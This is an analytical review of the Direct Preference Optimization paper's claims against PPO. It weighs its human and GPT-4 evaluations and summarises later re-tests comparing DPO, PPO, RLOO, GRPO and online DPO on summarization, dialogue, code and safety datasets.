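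An earlier result suggests that PPO can transfer better than this. The conference version of Stiennon and colleagues' *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reported that their reinforcement-learning models, also without training on news, wrote summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles nearly as good as the human ones. Their models and evaluation differed from those in the DPO paper, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the DPO paper's PPO policy may have been a weak example of the method.

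### Checking GPT-4 against people

The DPO paper used 25 volunteers to test whether GPT-4's choices could stand in for human ones. The volunteers were Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, mostly in computer science, and each was assigned 25 pairs of summaries to judge. The results exclude the answers of one volunteer who finished late.

The volunteers compared each of three sets of summaries with the ones PPO produced at temperature 0, its best setting. GPT-4 judged the same pairs using two prompts. The "simple" prompt asked which summary better covered the post's most important points. The "concise" prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

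| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 concise | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 simple | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4 concise agrees with a human | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4 simple agrees with a human | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Two humans agree | 65% | not measured | 87% |

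The 58% comes from the paper's only direct human comparison of DPO and PPO. The study assigned two people to each of 150 pairs, but one volunteer did not respond, which left about 125 pairs with two judgments and 25 with one. Two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time, compared with about 51% by chance, so the 272 judgments were not independent. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 51% to 65%, compared with about 52% to 64% if the judgments had been independent.

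The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because, at 25 judgments each, only 11 people can have compared DPO with PPO, so the result depends partly on their tastes. The comparison is decent evidence that these readers preferred this DPO model to this PPO model, probably by a small margin.

GPT-4 favored DPO over PPO in 54% of comparisons with the concise prompt and 47% with the simple one. With about 150 different pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so neither is clearly different from an even split. The main results use the concise prompt because GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and the concise prompt's win rates were generally closer to the human ones.

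The table supports this for DPO and SFT. On individual DPO–PPO pairs, however, GPT-4's choices matched people's slightly more often with the simple prompt (70%, compared with 67%). The choice of prompt was reasonable, since the volunteers chose DPO's summaries more often than GPT-4 did with either prompt. But that choice means GPT-4's win rates add little support for DPO's lead beyond the human study.

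The human study did not clearly show that PPO had improved on the SFT model it started from. Volunteers preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, and with 122 judgments the confidence interval runs from about 34% to 52%. GPT-4's judgments showed a larger improvement. One of the three sample PPO summaries in the paper's appendix also ends in a long row of dots, a glitch that more careful training might have removed. Later work on the same dataset, such as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), obtained clear gains from PPO.

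### Single-turn dialogue

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each ends with two replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. The test covered conversations with a single exchange. No suitable SFT model existed, so Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on the preferred replies. This Preferred-FT model became the reference policy for DPO. GPT-4 then compared each method's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset.

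Among the methods that didn't need extra compute to generate a reply, only DPO beat the dataset's preferred replies. It did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, or better, while generating one reply per prompt instead of 128. Best-of-N sampling stopped improving at about 64 to 128 samples, so a larger N would probably not have changed the result. DPO also reached its best win rate fairly early in training, and its lead over the dataset's replies was fairly steady across sampling temperatures.

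*Direct Preference Optimization* tested a public PPO model on this task instead of training its own. The user reciprocate had uploaded the model, *ppo_hh_pythia-6B*, to Hugging Face in January 2023. No prompt or temperature the paper tried made it beat the base Pythia-2.8B, even though its name suggests a model about twice the size. This probably reflects the particular model more than PPO, and the paper did not use it as its PPO benchmark. The paper instead treated best of 128 as a rough substitute for PPO, because both optimize the same reward and because of its results on Reddit summaries.

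The paper supports its claim about dialogue by comparing DPO with Best of 128 rather than with a matched PPO run. Best of 128 is a strong baseline, but keeping the best of 128 samples moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 3.9, whereas PPO can move it much further if β is small. Moving further might improve the replies, or it might exploit errors in the reward model and make them worse. The experiment does establish that, on this dataset, DPO roughly matched the quality of a sampling method that requires far more computation.

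The evaluation of dialogue was also weaker. The human study covered only summaries, so nobody systematically checked GPT-4's judgments of dialogue. The dialogue prompt asked GPT-4 which reply was more helpful and did not mention length, even though the paper reports that GPT-4 favored long summaries unless told to value conciseness.

Four sample judgments in the appendix show how evaluation by GPT-4 could go wrong. When a user asked "what is 7 plus 2", DPO's model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred reply, "11", and called it accurate. When another user wanted help with an essay on the civil rights movement, DPO's model produced a repetitive reply that ran into the length limit. GPT-4 preferred it to a short reply that asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4 did better on a question about why the United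 States entered the Second World War, rejecting a long answer from DPO's model that included made-up alliances.

The arithmetic error counted against DPO, so such mistakes do not always favor it. Four examples are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 was wrong or which method gained overall. The "11" also shows that the dataset's preferred replies, which served as the baseline, were sometimes poor, so beating them more than half the time is easier than beating good human answers that often.

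### Limits that the authors named

Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left much larger ones to future work. They also called for more study of how DPO behaves on unfamiliar prompts, and of whether a model trained with DPO could use unlabeled prompts by labeling its own outputs.

Another open question was over-optimization, the decline in quality that Stiennon and colleagues saw when they optimized too hard against a reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can be wrong too. The DPO paper reports a slight drop in the dialogue win rate late in training and leaves open whether this was over-optimization.

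The paper warns that GPT-4's win rates depend on the prompt. In its human study, changing GPT-4's prompt moved DPO's win rate against PPO by seven points, more than the four points that separated the two methods in the main summarization result.

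## How the claim about PPO was received and re-tested

The machine learning community took up DPO quickly. NeurIPS 2023 accepted 3,540 of about 13,300 submissions and gave awards to four new papers in its main track. The DPO paper was one of two runners-up. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) list DPO co-author Chelsea Finn among the six members of the main-track awards committee. They say the decision process took conflicts of interest into account but don't describe how.

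Developers of open models had already begun using DPO. Ivison and colleagues name Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as strong models trained with it. In March 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues) sorted the follow-up work into four branches with dozens of variants. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency.

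DPO's popularity is weak evidence that it gives better models than PPO, since people also choose methods because they need less compute. Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that DPO did well on academic benchmarks, while the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. They suspected that the academic PPO baselines were poor.

### Re-tests on the same datasets

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained models on the two human-preference datasets from the DPO paper, TL;DR and Helpful and Harmless (HH). GPT-4 compared their outputs on 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries for TL;DR and the preferred replies for HH.

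| Win rate | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

In the top two rows, DPO ties with PPO on summaries and beats it by a wide margin on dialogue. These results are limited support for the 2023 paper, because the other rows show that this PPO was a weak point of comparison. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats a whole response as one action and makes it more likely if its reward is above a baseline, here the running average of past rewards. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws several responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. If two responses score 2 and 0, their advantages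 (reward minus baseline) are 2 and −2. Neither method needs a value network.

PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO all used the same reward model on each dataset, so RLOO's lead of about 30 points over PPO on Llama-7B must come from better optimization. RLOO also beat DPO in all three columns, though its lead over DPO on Llama-7B is small enough to be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues got the opposite result for PPO on HH, using Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the other 28% ties. When GPT-4 instead compared each method's replies with the dataset's preferred replies, as in the DPO paper, PPO's lead was much smaller. PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

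A third study had mixed results. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B with DPO and PPO as baselines for their own PPO variant, *MA-RLHF*. DPO did worse than PPO on TL;DR. On HH, DPO did better in the GPT-4 evaluation, even though PPO had the higher average reward model score, 1.31 to 0.64. The GPT-4 evaluations used only 50 prompts per dataset, so a win rate could easily be off by more than ten points.

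Later papers have cited whichever result supports their argument. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) repeats the 2023 finding that PPO does worse than DPO. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues cited the 42–28–30 split as evidence of DPO's drawbacks.

### How much PPO tuning matters

Xu and colleagues made three changes to an ordinary PPO implementation:

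- **Advantage normalization** rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so the scale of the rewards no longer sets the size of the update.
- **Large batches** average each update over more sampled responses, which makes it less noisy.
- **A moving-average reference model** drifts slowly toward the current policy, so the KL penalty ties the policy less tightly to the original SFT model.

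They added these one at a time. For HH, they scored the replies with a reward model that was not used in training. For code, they counted the problems solved in two programming datasets, APPS (five attempts per problem) and CodeContests (1,000 attempts per problem).

| | HH score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
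| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO made the 34-billion-parameter model worse at code, but PPO with the three changes improved it. The changes hardly mattered on dialogue. Even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611 on HH, so the changes can't explain PPO's lead there.

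Tuning better explains PPO's weak performance in *Back to Basics*. In that paper, Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO earned less reward the more it relied on its value network's predictions partway through a response. These predictions reduce noise but add bias, and a policy that starts from a good SFT model needs less noise reduction. PPO's clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

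This complicates the DPO paper's argument that PPO suffers from noisy gradients. A good baseline did help, since RLOO beat REINFORCE, but RLOO computes its baseline from a few extra samples instead of training a second network.

PPO can also go wrong in a careful implementation. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and their win rates fell below 20%. Some of their summaries had no spaces between words.

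### The code result

Xu and colleagues' most lopsided result comes from CodeContests. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none.

PPO and DPO received different feedback in this experiment. PPO's reward came from running test cases on programs the policy had just written, while DPO learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. Neither used human preferences or a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't test two ways of using the same comparisons.

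A score of zero also means that training had broken the model, which was writing meaningless code after one epoch. The experiment shows that offline DPO can fail badly on code, but the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary preference training.

On APPS, the feedback for DPO and PPO was more similar. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the base model, labelled them with the test cases and used them to train a model with DPO. That model solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, still below the SFT model's 38.6% and PPO's 44.4%. PPO kept collecting new programs as the model improved, so its training data still differed from DPO's.

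### Identical preference data

Ivison and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of DPO and PPO from 2024. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model and gave both methods the same preference pairs from each of five datasets, up to 60,908 pairs per dataset. They averaged scores over six benchmark categories, such as coding and safety. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
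|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered more, since switching from HH to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 3.2 points. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) interprets this study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. The table doesn't support that, because PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, was as large as on any other.

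The averages combine uneven results. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 points higher in reasoning, possibly because its models more often worked through problems step by step, but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but nearly all of that difference came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where it led by 12.1 points. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

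A rerun with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and UltraFeedback gave DPO 64.1 and PPO 64.9. (One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better here, but the table of results has PPO ahead.)

### Whether a separate reward model helps

PPO might do better because a separate reward model scores unfamiliar responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* tests this directly on TL;DR. Explicit reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters picked the human-preferred summary in 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs. DPO models trained on the same pairs in the same order were less accurate at all three sizes and with all four random seeds.

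One suggested cause is that a reward model can change its score through a single output layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. The test may also have put DPO at a disadvantage. It used the reward model's learning rate, which was three times the DPO paper's default, and a β of 0.05, which was a tenth of the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries. The result is good evidence that the two rewards differ in practice, but better settings might narrow the gap.

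More accurate rewards don't necessarily produce much better policies. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the average score from choosing the best of 16 responses rose from 56.9 to 61.1. The average score after PPO training rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better results on school mathematics. The quality of the reward model probably explains some of PPO's advantage, but its effect here was small outside mathematics.

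### Length and the choice of judge

In *Back to Basics*, replies on HH with Llama-7B averaged 16.5 tokens for PPO, 60.6 for RLOO (with four samples per prompt) and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 may have favored DPO partly because its replies were longer, though a 16-token reply is often too short to be helpful. RLOO's win rate was about the same as DPO's, even though its replies were roughly 40% shorter. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones.

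In *MA-RLHF*, which method won on HH depended on the judge, and neither judge's result is strong enough to settle the matter. The reward model scored PPO higher, but PPO had been trained against that same reward model, so its high score is unsurprising. GPT-4 isn't clearly the better judge, though. When Chai and colleagues checked both against human choices on summaries from 2-billion-parameter models, the reward model agreed with people 76% of the time and GPT-4 only 58%.

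### Training on fresh samples

PPO may also do better because it uses on-policy data. Xu and colleagues explored this on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, starting from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. After DPO, 55.4% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. When they fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from SafeRLHF before applying DPO, the DPO figure rose to 71.8%.

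They then ran DPO iteratively. In each round, the latest model wrote new answers and a learned reward model labelled them. After four rounds, 99.9% of the answers were safe, although they were still much less helpful than PPO's. Iterative DPO also narrowed the gap with PPO on HH, where GPT-4 preferred PPO in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO in 28%.

A more recent experiment better isolates the effect of fresh data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied how often they updated the model that generated them. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model. Online DPO used responses from the current model at every step, and the semi-online version in the table updated the generating model every 10 steps. A reward model labelled the responses to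 ordinary user requests, and a program checked the answers to mathematics problems.

Their comparison was with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has become widely used in place of PPO. GRPO is based on PPO but has no value network. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, much as in RLOO.

| | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
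|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how well a model answers open-ended requests, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates. Moving from offline to online DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 30 points without changing the loss. When both methods trained on fresh samples, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had no consistent advantage over online DPO. The two were close on mathematics, and each scored higher on Arena-Hard with one of the two judges.

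*Humanline* (2025) cites an earlier finding that PPO performs about as well as offline DPO when trained on static data. Together with the online DPO results, this makes fresh sampling the best-supported explanation for why well-run reinforcement learning outperforms DPO as published. It isn't the whole explanation, since iterative DPO, which also samples fresh responses, still trailed PPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Theory doesn't settle which method should perform better either. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO finds a better policy than both RLHF and offline DPO.

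Online DPO loses much of what made DPO attractive, because it has to generate responses during training and, for open-ended tasks, needs a reward model to label them. It still avoids PPO's value network. Semi-online training recovers some of the efficiency, because many machines can generate responses in parallel between updates to the generator. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the generator once every 100 steps and still reached 58.9% on Math500, as good as fully online training.

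Offline DPO therefore remains a reasonable choice when computing power is scarce and the preference data are good. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that training with PPO takes four to eight times as much computing power, and recommends PPO when the data cover too few kinds of response or the model needs to explore beyond them.

These comparisons may not carry over to much larger models. Apart from those in the code experiments, the models had at most 13 billion parameters, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of training methods can reverse as models grow.
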